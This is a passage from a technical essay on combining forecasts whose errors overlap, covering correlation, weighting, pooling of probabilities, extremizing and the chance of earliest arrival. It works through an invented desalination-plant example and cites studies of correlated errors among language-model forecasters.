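Both figures need some caution. The recession year 2009 strongly influences the results, and excluding it cuts the estimated effect of trade errors by about two thirds. The study also shows only a correlation, since an institution may form its views of world trade and of Germany together. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, tried to separate cause from correlation by using only the part of an institution's assumption error that the other institutions' errors could predict. They found that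 the older method had understated the effect of trade errors. In their simplest version, the estimate rose from about 0.08 to between 0.10 and 0.11 points of squared growth error for each point of squared trade error. The estimated effect of oil price errors became ambiguous and was negative in some versions.

The technique works only if other institutions' errors predict one's own. For trade and oil they did, which is direct evidence of shared mistakes. This does not fully settle the question of cause, because a financial crisis can make every institution's trade assumption wrong and also harm the German economy in other ways, such as through bank lending.

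Overlap among epidemic models can limit the benefit of combining their forecasts. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), Dudley and Eisenberg examined models that American research groups submitted to a national COVID-19 forecasting hub. The errors of the weekly case models they compared had an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. They attribute this similarity to a narrow range of modelling techniques, reliance on the same few data series on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and the tuning of each model for its own accuracy without regard for what it adds to the others.

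For COVID-19 deaths, the hub combined 28 models. On a scale where 1 is the error of repeating the latest figure, the median model scored 0.87. The combination scored 0.66, only just better than the best single model at 0.67. The variance formula gives a similar result. With a correlation of 0.60, averaging 28 equally good models multiplies the typical error by √(0.6 + 0.4/28), or 0.78, which would reduce 0.87 to 0.68 and make the effective number of methods 1.6. The close match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the models were not equally good, but a correlation of this size is enough to explain why combining 28 models reduced the error so little.

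The overlap among climate models is easier to trace, because research centres inherit and exchange computer code. In a 2013 paper, *Climate Model Genealogy*, Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of these models based on how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same centre tended to sit on neighbouring branches, as did models from different centres that shared an atmospheric component, and new models resembled their predecessors. Counting the models in a climate average therefore overstates the number of separate attempts to describe the climate. This method is useful for long-range forecasting because it can reveal overlap between models before the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

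### Language models as forecasters

Asking several AI language models for a probability and averaging their answers is an easy way to combine forecasts. The models may not be independent, even though they come from competing companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is slightly too high.) All three also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.14 on average, so their average forecast was too high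 by 0.11.

The figure of 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes, because part of it comes from chance. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and each answers 50%, give or take a random slip of about ten percentage points. Even if their slips are unrelated, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because each toss moves both errors by 50 percentage points in the same direction. Only removing the slips could have improved these forecasts. Chance also affects errors in predicted arrival dates. An earthquake that delays the desalination plant by three years adds three years to every method's error, whatever the methods have in common.

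One way round this problem is to compare the predictions themselves. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained in forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every combination of five forecasts from the five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two from the specially trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers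 work for a forecasting company and give no margins of error, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact points.

When forecasts share errors, their average can be less accurate than answering 50% to every question. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast events on a prediction market. On 94 questions that resolved after the end of every model's training data, the plain average had a mean squared error of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. An average can score worse than 0.25 only if it is often on the wrong side of 50%, which requires many of the models to err in the same direction. Weights that Douven fitted on earlier questions reduced the error to 0.241, and they tended to favour models whose errors differed from the others' over models that were accurate on their own.

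Larger studies outside forecasting suggest that the overlap will not disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

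### How to find the overlap

The obvious way to test whether methods tend to err together is to correlate their past errors, but a short track record makes the estimate very imprecise. Suppose two methods have each forecast the same ten earlier technologies, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. If the same range applied to every pair of five methods, the effective number of independent methods could be anything from barely more than one to about six. It can exceed five because negative correlations make it larger than the actual number.

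The usual correlation coefficient also misses a shared bias, because it measures each error from that method's average error. If two methods are both about six years early every time, with small unrelated variations, their correlation is near zero. An analyst should therefore check the average errors too. Correlations can also change over time, and Dudley and Eisenberg recommend recalculating them over a moving window. Some of their results looked inconsistent because different pairs of models had been active in different periods.

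Even when methods have no track record, an analyst can list each method's inputs, change one at a time, and see which forecasts move. The table shows the results for the three membrane forecasts of the ten-cent plant. Each row gives the delay in years when one input is worse by one standard deviation, the typical size of a mistake in that input. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Input made worse | Cost trend | Engineering model | Survey of engineers |
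|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | +6 | +8 | +6 |
| Working life of a membrane | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Starting year of the trend | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of engineers to ask | 0 | 0 | +8 |

If mistakes in the four inputs are unrelated and their effects add up, the variance of a method's error is the sum of the squares in its column. All three methods have a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 years. The correlation between two methods comes from the rows in which both methods' dates move. It is (6 × 8)/100 = 0.48 for the cost trend and the engineering model, 0.48 for the engineering model and the survey, and 0.36 for the cost trend and the survey. The average correlation is 0.44, so the three methods are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and their average date has a standard deviation of 7.9 years.

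In the table, the electricity price delays the average date by (6 + 8 + 6)/3 = 6.7 years, which accounts for 44 of the total variance of 63. If the future price of electricity were known, the standard deviation would drop to 4.3 years. Adding more methods with the same average correlation could never bring it below 6.6 years. An expert on power markets is therefore more useful here than any number of further desalination forecasts.

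The test has to cover inputs that don't appear in a list of parameters. The cost trend contains no electricity price, but if electricity got cheaper throughout the years it covers, extending the trend assumes that electricity will keep getting cheaper. To test this, the analyst has to subtract past electricity costs, extend the trend in the remaining costs, and add electricity costs at the new price. For the survey, the analyst can ask a random half of the engineers to assume a high electricity price and the other half to assume a low one. The engineers may adjust their answers too little, which would make the survey seem more independent than it is.

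An input that moves every forecast is harmless if its value is certain, so the table uses standard deviations to make the size of each change reflect real uncertainty. The test finds only the premises that somebody thinks to change. For example, all three forecasts assume a membrane plant, but no row of the table would show this. The same test is useful for forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability, where several methods may depend on one projection of effective compute (the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms).

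### When agreement is evidence

When three methods arrive at nearly the same date, their agreement is evidence only about the errors they do not share, because an error that affects two forecasts equally disappears from the difference between them. The cost trend and the survey agree to within three years. This makes it less likely that the trend starts in a badly misleading year, or that the survey reached an unusually hopeful group of engineers, because either mistake alone would probably have moved the dates further apart. The agreement is not evidence about the electricity price, which moves both dates by six years.

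A shared premise also limits how confident anyone should become. Suppose the electricity projection has a 70% chance of being right. If it is right, the methods together give a 90% chance that the plant opens by 2045, and if it is wrong, the chance is 20%. The overall probability is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

More methods that rely on the projection could raise the 90% to at most 100%, and the overall probability would still be only 76%. A study of the power market that raised confidence in the projection from 70% to 90% would bring the overall probability to 83%, even without another forecast of the plant.

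Agreement between forecasts is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed, which depends on how the forecasters reached their dates as well as on their inputs. If a team adjusts its cost model until the result looks reasonable beside the published forecasts, its agreement with them is not new evidence. Participants in a Delphi study likewise revise their answers after seeing the group's, so the narrower range in the last round is partly a result of the procedure. The revised answers may be more accurate, but the first-round answers better indicate how far the experts agree independently.

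People and language models can share an assumption, so comparing their forecasts may not expose it. On Spiro's 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the language models overestimated the chance of a yes by 0.249 on average, and the human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated it by 0.250. Someone who used one group to check the other might have mistaken this shared bias for confirmation. Spiro suggests that the models absorbed human biases from their training text. The evidence for this is thin, since the broader pattern rests on only five subject areas, and the human forecasters erred slightly in the other direction on eight later technology questions. But the explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat a language model as an independent check on the kind of writing it was trained on.

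Agreement is most useful when it comes from methods with conflicting premises. If one team assumes cheap electricity and another assumes expensive electricity, and both still expect the plant around 2045, then the date probably doesn't depend much on the price of power, unless some other difference between the teams offsets it. The analyst can check by swapping the two prices and rerunning both forecasts. If neither date moves much, the city can set electricity prices aside and look for a premise that the two teams share.

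## Choosing weights and pooling probabilities when methods overlap

An analyst will want to give overlapping methods less weight than independent ones. Bates and Granger derived the best weights for two forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended the result to larger sets in 1974. Calculating these weights requires good estimates of the size of each method's errors and the correlation between them, which people forecasting a new technology rarely have.

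### The weights that minimize variance

Suppose that an engineering model and a survey both forecast the ten-cent desalination plant without bias. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years, the survey's have one of 12 years, and the error correlation is 0.5. The covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, is 60. If the model has weight w and the survey 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

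100w² + 144(1 − w)² + 2 × 60w(1 − w)

With s₁² and s₂² for the two variances and c for the covariance, this is smallest at

w = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c) = (144 − 60) / (100 + 144 − 120) = 0.68

The combined variance is then 87.1, compared with 91 for equal weights and 100 for the model alone.

For a larger set, the analyst arranges the variances and covariances in a square table, the covariance matrix Σ. The best weights are

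w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The reasoning behind the formula is simpler than it looks. Take the covariance between each method's error and the error of the whole combination. If it were lower for one method than for another, moving a little weight to that method would reduce the combined variance. At the best weights, all these covariances must therefore be equal, and the formula finds the weights that make them equal.

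When methods nearly duplicate each other, one of them can get a negative weight. If the correlation in the example rises to 0.9, the weights become 1.29 for the model and −0.29 for the survey. If the model gives 2040 and the survey 2044, the combined date is about 2039, earlier than both. The survey now makes nearly the same mistakes as the model, only larger, so when its date is later than the model's, both dates are probably too late. To avoid negative weights with two forecasts, the correlation must be lower than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 10/12 or 0.83 (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016, *The forecast combination puzzle*).

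The more alike two methods are, the smaller the difference in accuracy that produces a negative weight. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) conclude that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights are very unstable in such cases. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, so the right weights are a half each. If the errors in the analyst's data have standard deviations of 10 and 11 years, the formula gives weights of 1.375 and −0.375. If chance reverses the two standard deviations, the weights swap. With only ten past errors for each method, misestimating the ratio of the standard deviations by 10% is common.

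Most researchers therefore forbid negative weights. Zou and colleagues explain that this gives the same result as leaving the weights free but lowering the covariances of the methods that would have had negative weights. In effect, the analyst discounts the most extreme estimates of overlap, which is sensible when the record is short. Radchenko and colleagues accept that the practice has merits but show that it is not optimal.

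### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, weights estimated from past errors seldom do better than equal weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. It is a puzzle because equal weights are among those the formula can produce, so the best weights can't do worse.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that equal weights often outperform estimated ones because weights estimated from a limited number of observations contain error. If the best weights are equal, estimating them can only move the combination away from the best one. If the best weights are nearly equal, estimation error may still reduce accuracy by more than the better weights would improve it. They tested this explanation with simulations and by re-examining an earlier study by Stock and Watson, where they concluded that the advantage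 of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

Claeskens and colleagues put the explanation into a formula. The textbook derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but weights estimated from data are themselves subject to chance. If they are independent of the two forecasts, the combined variance increases by

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

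In the first example, the difference between the two forecasts has a variance of 124. If the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating it adds 0.04 × 124, or about 5, to the variance of the combined forecast. The total rises from 87.1 to about 92, slightly worse than with equal weights. In most applications the weights and forecasts come from the same data and are not independent, which can also bias the combination. If the engineering model tends to get extra weight when its date is too late, the combined date will be too late on average, even though neither forecast is biased. Claeskens and colleagues point out that a combination with estimated weights may not even improve on the individual forecasts.

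In *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating weights for m forecasts from T past observations raises the expected variance above the best achievable by a fraction (m − 1)/T, under conditions that favour estimation. Equal weights in the two-method example have a variance 4.5% above the best, so estimated weights do better only if 1/T is below 0.045, which requires both methods' errors on at least 23 earlier technologies. With five methods and the same potential gain, the analyst would need errors on about 90 technologies.

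Elliott and Liao also looked at forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. The optimal weights were always more accurate than the plain average on the data used to estimate them, as they must be, but on other data the plain average was more accurate for about half of the groups. The forecasters were similar in accuracy and had positively correlated errors, which left little for the weights to improve.

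In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) propose a different explanation for the puzzle. They show that when forecasters fit each model to the data before choosing the weights, as they usually do, uncertainty from the fitting can hide large differences between weights. In one simulation, the best weight on one of two models was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard statistical test detected the improvement over equal weights less than half the time. Some of the studies behind the puzzle may therefore have missed real gains.

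Their remedy is to fit the models and the weights in one step, so that each model suits its role in the combination. They report that this removes the puzzle in an example using daily American share returns. Their mathematics also implies that in very large samples, estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the comparison. The drawback of estimating weights that Claeskens and colleagues describe matters most in small samples, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. The small-sample account is more relevant to technology forecasts. Fitting everything in one step requires access to every model and a long series of data, and forecasters cannot refit a survey of engineers.

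Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) consider causes other than estimation error for the weak performance of weighted combinations, including weighting formulas that do not suit the data and the screening of forecasts before they are combined. Forecasts that survive screening tend to be about equally good, so weighting them has less effect. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the weights directly, using artificial series mixed from two standard models in known proportions. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) instead adjusts the combined forecast for patterns in its errors over time. In Bates and Granger's original airline example, this correction could help more than combining had. It works for a monthly series but not for a single arrival date, which has no previous error to correct.

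A compromise between equal and optimal weights is to ignore the correlations and weight each method in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. Bates and Granger suggested this, and simulations by Smith and Wallis support it. In the example, the model gets a weight of 0.59 and the combined variance is 88.0, which captures about three quarters of the possible gain without an estimate of the covariance. But these weights also ignore overlap. If three methods are equally accurate and two are near-duplicates, all three get the same weight.

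### Averaging within groups first

A simple way to deal with near-duplicate forecasts is to average them with each other before combining them with anything else. Suppose methods A, B and C each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and those of C are independent of both. The average of A and B has a variance of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, and averaging that with C gives a variance of (0.95 + 1)/4 = 0.488.

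| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Group A with B first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.488 |
| Optimal weights | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.487 | 0.487 |

Grouping achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and the analyst only needs to know that A and B belong together, not that their correlation is 0.9. In this example, grouping beats equal weights only if that correlation is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If A and B are independent, grouping them raises the variance from 0.333 to 0.375.

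Grouping the wrong methods is worse than not grouping them at all. Suppose A is a cost trend, B is an engineering model that relies on the same electricity projection as A, and C is another trend, based on unrelated data. Someone who sorts methods by technique would group A and C and give B half the weight. The variance of the combined forecast is then 0.6, higher than with equal weights.

The analyst usually decides the groups, with or without an algorithm. According to Wang and colleagues, Aiolfi and Timmermann used an algorithm to sort forecasts by past performance, averaged each group, and then estimated weights for the groups. This leaves fewer weights to estimate, but equally accurate methods do not necessarily make the same mistakes. Wang, Kang and Li warn that measures of diversity based on such groups depend heavily on the algorithm. When there is no record of past errors, the best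 guide is a list of the inputs that change each forecast. The analyst should draw up the groups before seeing the forecast dates, because it is easy to find reasons to group forecasts one dislikes.

Sometimes the forecasts don't fall into natural groups. For example, the three membrane forecasts in the earlier table of inputs overlap to similar degrees. Equal weights are good enough for them, because the optimal weights would reduce the variance of their average only from 62.7 to 62.4.

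Grouping also gives extra weight to a method simply because it is unlike the others. Grouping the three membrane forecasts, for example, would give the science-fiction novel's date of 2090 half the weight and move the combined date from 2053 under equal weights to 2065.5. A method should therefore get its own group only if it is at least roughly as accurate as the others.

### Dropping forecasts

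A trimmed mean leaves the highest and lowest forecasts out of the average, whatever their source. With forecasts of 2038, 2041, 2044 and 2090, it averages only 2041 and 2044, giving 2042.5, so the 2090 forecast has little effect. Other trimming rules use past performance to decide which forecasts to drop. Wang and colleagues describe one by Lichtendahl and Winkler that first removes models less accurate than a naive benchmark, then excludes pairs with highly correlated errors.

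Dropping a forecast can be the best choice even when it is as accurate as the others. Suppose three methods each have an error variance of 1. The first two methods' errors are uncorrelated, and the third's have a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Averaging all three forecasts gives an error variance of 0.556, but averaging only the first two gives 0.5, and no other weights do better. Elliott and Liao prove a general version of this result. If all the forecasts are equally accurate and neither the correlations nor the best weights are negative, then in the cases where equal weights fall furthest short of the best weights, the best combination drops some forecasts and averages the rest equally.

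A poor record does not always justify exclusion. Wang and colleagues cite an example by Hendry and Clements in which a sudden shift makes the previously better model fail badly and the previously inferior one outperform it. This matters particularly in technology forecasting, where the team with the outlying date may be the only one that expects such a shift. Trimming by value alone treats that team's forecast the same as a novelist's.

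### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

When forecasts are whole distributions, the analyst has to decide what to average as well as how to weight the forecasts. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the forecasts give to arrival by each date. Quantile averaging instead takes the average of the dates at which the forecasts reach each probability. On a graph with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging does so horizontally.

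Suppose two teams forecast the arrival of the desalination plant with normal distributions, one with a median of 2030 and the other with a median of 2050, both with a standard deviation of 4 years. The first team gives a 69% chance of arrival by 2032 and the second gives almost none, so the linear pool gives 35%. Quantile averaging produces a normal distribution with a median of 2040 and the same standard deviation, which gives a chance of only 2%.

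| Combined forecast | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2040 | 2040 |
| Chance of arrival by 2032 | 35% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival between 2035 and 2045 | 11% | 79% |
| Dates with 10% and 90% probability | 2027 and 2053 | 2035 and 2045 |

The two combinations have the same median, but a city would plan very differently depending on which one it used. In the linear pool, 2040 is one of the least likely years between 2030 and 2050, while in the quantile average it is the most likely.

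The linear pool suits teams that disagree about which of two situations holds. If the first team assumes that the government will subsidize electricity and the second assumes that it won't, the plant will probably arrive near 2030 or near 2050. The weights should then be the probabilities of the two policies. Quantile averaging is better when both teams estimate the same quantity with separate errors. If they estimated the same fall in membrane costs from different samples of plants, the truth may well lie between their results.

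Wang and colleagues report that two studies, by Lichtendahl and colleagues and by Busetti, compared simple averages of probabilities and of quantiles and generally preferred quantile averaging, partly because it gives narrower distributions. That advantage depends on the individual distributions being believable. If both teams had accurate standard deviations of 4 years and unrelated errors, their medians would be 20 or more years apart less than once in 2,000 cases. A gap that wide means at least one team is overconfident or they have answered different questions. The spread of the quantile average does not reflect this gap, because it would be the same if the medians were one year apart.

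Quantile averaging also has trouble with forecasts that allow for failure. Suppose one team gives a 30% chance that the plant never arrives and another gives 5%. The linear pool gives 17.5%. The first team's probability of arrival never exceeds 70%, so it has no dates to average above that level. Treating "never" as an infinitely late date makes the average infinite there, so the combined chance of "never" is 30% even if the second team is certain the plant will arrive. An analyst can avoid this by pooling the chance of eventual arrival separately, then averaging the dates each team gives assuming the plant arrives.

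### Why a pool of good forecasts is too cautious

Even when every forecast in it is calibrated, a linear pool can be badly calibrated. Wang and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with a theoretical demonstration of this, and the formula for diversity helps explain why. The variance of a linear pool is

average variance of the distributions + diversity of their means

If two calibrated methods have errors with a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.6, the expected diversity of their dates (the mean squared distance from their average) is 20. The linear pool then has a variance of about 120, or a standard deviation of 11.0 years. But the expected squared error of the average date is the average squared error minus the diversity, 100 − 20 = 80, or a standard deviation of 8.9 years. Disagreement between the methods widens the pool but also makes their average more accurate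 than either method. Quantile averaging keeps the standard deviation at 10 years, which is closer to 8.9 but still too wide.

Hora showed in 2004 that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its component forecasts when they are too narrow, because pooling adds spread that offsets some of their overconfidence. Jose and colleagues added that the pool may remain overconfident if the forecasters are overconfident but hardly disagree. Methods that share assumptions are likely to be in this position, because a shared mistake doesn't make their forecasts differ.

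Averaging probabilities of a single event can make a forecast too cautious in the same way. Suppose that, before considering the evidence, the plant is as likely as not to open by 2040. Two analysts each have a separate, independent piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so each correctly gives a probability of 80% or 20%. If both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But each piece of evidence gives odds of 4 to 1, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, and the right probability is 94%.

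Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1. One way is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, the right answer for the two analysts. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled probability through a curve fitted to past results. In its symmetrical form, the curve can raise probabilities that are above 50% and lower those that are below it. Wang and colleagues report mixed evidence for such corrections. One study found that the beta-transformed pool did better than equal weights, while another, by Baran and Lerch, found no substantial difference between simple and more elaborate pools.

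If the two analysts have read the same report, their agreement adds no evidence, so 80% is already right and extremizing makes the forecast worse. Over many such cases, moving the forecast to 94% raises the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.18. When analysts agree based on independent evidence, the same change lowers the error from 0.075 to 0.055.

Partial overlap calls for a smaller correction. If the event starts at even odds and the evidence behind the forecasts is normally distributed, equally strong and equally correlated, the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds should be raised to a power equal to the effective number of methods. Five methods with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent methods. If all five give 80%, the combined probability should be 88%. Treating them as independent would give 99.9%.

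The direction of the correction depends on the starting odds. Suppose that only 10% of comparable projects succeed, and two analysts both raise their estimate to 30%. Because their evidence is independent, the combined probability should be higher than 30%, at about 62%. A rule that pushes everything below 50% towards zero would give about 16%. Wang and colleagues cite recent work by Lichtendahl and colleagues showing that extremizing is not always appropriate, and a forecaster without a record to fit the correction on has to judge both the overlap and the starting odds. Extremizing the average forecast of the 15 language models in Douven's test would have made its score even worse, because the average was already too often on the wrong side of 50%.

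### When every model is wrong

All the weights so far allow for mistakes in the forecasts, but Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. As data arrive, a model gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. This works well if the true model is in the set, because its weight approaches one. But some model's weight will usually approach one even if every model is wrong.

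Suppose two models predict how often pilot desalination plants meet their cost targets. Model A gives each plant a 30% chance and model B gives 60%, but the true rate is 50%. After 100 plants, 50 of which met their targets, the data are about 794 times as probable under B as under A. If Bayesian model averaging started with equal weights, B now has a weight of 99.9%, and the combined forecast is practically 60%. Both models are wrong, but more data will only increase B's weight because B is closer to the true rate.

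Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on data held back from fitting the models. It doesn't require any of them to be true. In this example the best weights are one third for A and two thirds for B, because

⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 60% = 50%

which is exactly right even though both models are wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how Yao and colleagues brought stacking to Bayesian forecasts in 2018, and how other researchers choose weights in a similar way by maximizing the average logarithm of the probability that the pool gave to what happened. They also mention a criticism of the 2018 work, that averaging quantiles may be better than averaging distributions when the forecasters hold different information.

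Like other methods that estimate weights, stacking needs a lot of data. In tests by Pauwels and Vasnev, weights chosen by the logarithmic rule did poorly in small samples and became reliable only with a long record. The 100 pilot plants provide such a record, but three forecasts of a single opening date do not, and stacking cannot estimate weights without held-back data.

Stacking also can't produce a forecast outside the range of its models' forecasts. If the true success rate were 80%, stacking would give B all the weight and forecast 60%, the same as Bayesian model averaging. Adding a third model that forecasts 90% would solve the problem, but neither technique can supply a missing model. If both models describe membrane plants, someone has to estimate the chances of a freezing plant separately and add them to the forecast.

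## Forecasting arrival when several approaches could get there first

Averaging suits different estimates of the same event, such as the three forecasts for membranes. But membranes, evaporation and freezing are competing ways to make cheap water, which arrives as soon as any one of them works, so combining their chances requires a different rule.

### The formula for the earliest arrival

It is easiest to start with the chance that every approach misses a given date. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that approach i would deliver the technology by date t. It misses that date with probability 1 − Fᵢ(t). If the approaches are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product of these terms, which mathematicians write with the symbol Π. Therefore

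probability of arrival by t = 1 − Π(1 − Fᵢ(t))

Suppose that membranes have a 30% chance of reaching ten cents by 2040, evaporation 20% and freezing 10%. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496

or about 50%. Averaging the three chances would give 20%. That cannot be right, because membranes alone have a 30% chance, and water from a membrane plant is as cheap as any other ten-cent water.

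The same thing happens with dates. In the earlier table, the survey of engineers gave medians of 2044 for membranes, 2052 for evaporation and 2036 for freezing, which average to 2044. If the three dates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the median date of the first success is 2033. This is earlier than all three medians because freezing alone has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2036, and the other two approaches raise the chance that at least one succeeds by then.

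Several approaches that are each unlikely to succeed can also have a substantial combined chance. If ten independent approaches each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, even though an expert on any one of them could truthfully say that it will probably fail.

Picking the earliest date from several forecasts of the same approach is still a mistake, because that date tends to be too early. If three unbiased methods forecast the membrane plant with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10 years, the earliest of their dates will be about 8.5 years too early on average. The formula needs an unbiased estimate for each approach, because it doesn't cancel a bias they all share. If the true chances were 15%, 10% and 5% and the engineers doubled each one, the combined forecast would be 50%, nearly double the true combined chance of 27%.

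### When the approaches are not independent

However the approaches depend on one another, the combined chance is at least the largest individual chance and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is higher). In the example, it must lie between 30% and 60%. It is 30% if evaporation and freezing would reach ten cents by 2040 only if membranes did too. It is 60% if at most one approach could succeed by then.

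Approaches often depend on the same circumstances, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose cheap and expensive electricity are equally likely. The chances for membranes, evaporation and freezing are 50%, 35% and 18% with cheap electricity, and 10%, 5% and 2% with expensive electricity. Their overall chances are still 30%, 20% and 10%. But the chance of at least one success is 73% with cheap electricity and 16% with expensive electricity, which averages to 45%, compared with 50% if the approaches were independent. Ignoring the dependence would make the forecast five percentage points too high, and ignoring evaporation and freezing would make it fifteen points too low.

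The combined forecast also depends on how the survey words its question. The formula needs the date at which each approach would succeed if no rival had already succeeded. An engineer may instead give the chance that freezing reaches ten cents first, reasoning that work on it would stop as soon as membranes reached that price. Only one approach can be first, so these chances should be added. If the engineers' 30%, 20% and 10% are chances of being first by 2040, the combined chance is 60%. If the survey doesn't specify which kind of chance it wants, the analyst has to guess whether the combined chance is 50% or 60%.

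### Approaches first, methods afterwards

When each forecasting method covers several approaches, the analyst should combine the approaches within each method and then average the results across methods. Averaging first can give a different answer. Suppose a survey and an engineering model give these chances of success by 2045.

| Forecast method | Membranes | Evaporation | Freezing | At least one |
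|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of engineers | 60% | 50% | 40% | 88% |
| Engineering model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% |

Averaging the last column gives 58%. Averaging each approach first gives 35%, 30% and 25%, which the formula combines into 66%. The 66% is too high because the formula treats the three averages as independent, when the engineers' estimates are higher than the model's for every approach. If the model is right, all three chances are low.

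Often a method covers only one approach. Suppose that a cost trend gives membranes a 40% chance by 2040 and has nothing on evaporation or freezing, while a survey gives the earlier figures of 30%, 20% and 10%. Averaging the trend's 40% with the survey's combined 50% would give 45%, but the two numbers answer different questions, one about membranes and the other about cheap water. A better way is to borrow the survey's chances for the two missing approaches. The trend's combined chance is then

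1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.568

and its average with the survey's is 53%. The borrowing has a cost. Both forecasts now depend on the same engineers' opinions of evaporation and freezing, so their errors are more correlated than before.

### One approach as a soft upper bound

A forecast for a single approach is enough to estimate a date by which the technology as a whole will probably have arrived. Suppose a careful forecast gives membranes a 10% chance of reaching ten cents by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2055. Cheap water arrives as soon as any approach succeeds, so the chance of having it by 2055 is at least 90%, whatever the other approaches do. This makes 2055 a soft upper bound, a date by which cheap water will probably have arrived. Similarly, if a membrane plant can make water for ten cents, the cheapest method costs no more than that.

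A forecast of one approach sets only a minimum for the chance that the technology arrives by a given date. The forecast gives a 10% chance by 2032, but the chance of cheap water by then could be much higher, because a freezing plant might open in 2030. The late dates in such a forecast are therefore more informative about the technology than the early ones. Holden Karnofsky used this reasoning to defend a forecast of advanced AI against criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

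The bound depends on the forecast behind it, which can be wrong in several ways. First, the approach may not work at all. A team might forecast when electricity will be cheap enough for a ten-cent membrane plant and assume that the membranes will last. If there is a 25% chance that they can't be made to last at any price, the chance that this approach arrives by 2055 falls from 90% to 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%. That chance can't exceed 75% for any later date, so the forecast gives no upper bound at the 90% level.

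Approaches may also compete for the same money and people. The forecast for membranes probably assumes that research on them continues. Suppose there is a 30% chance that freezing becomes fashionable, attracts most of the funding and then fails, and that this would cut the chance of membranes succeeding by 2055 from 90% to 50%. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

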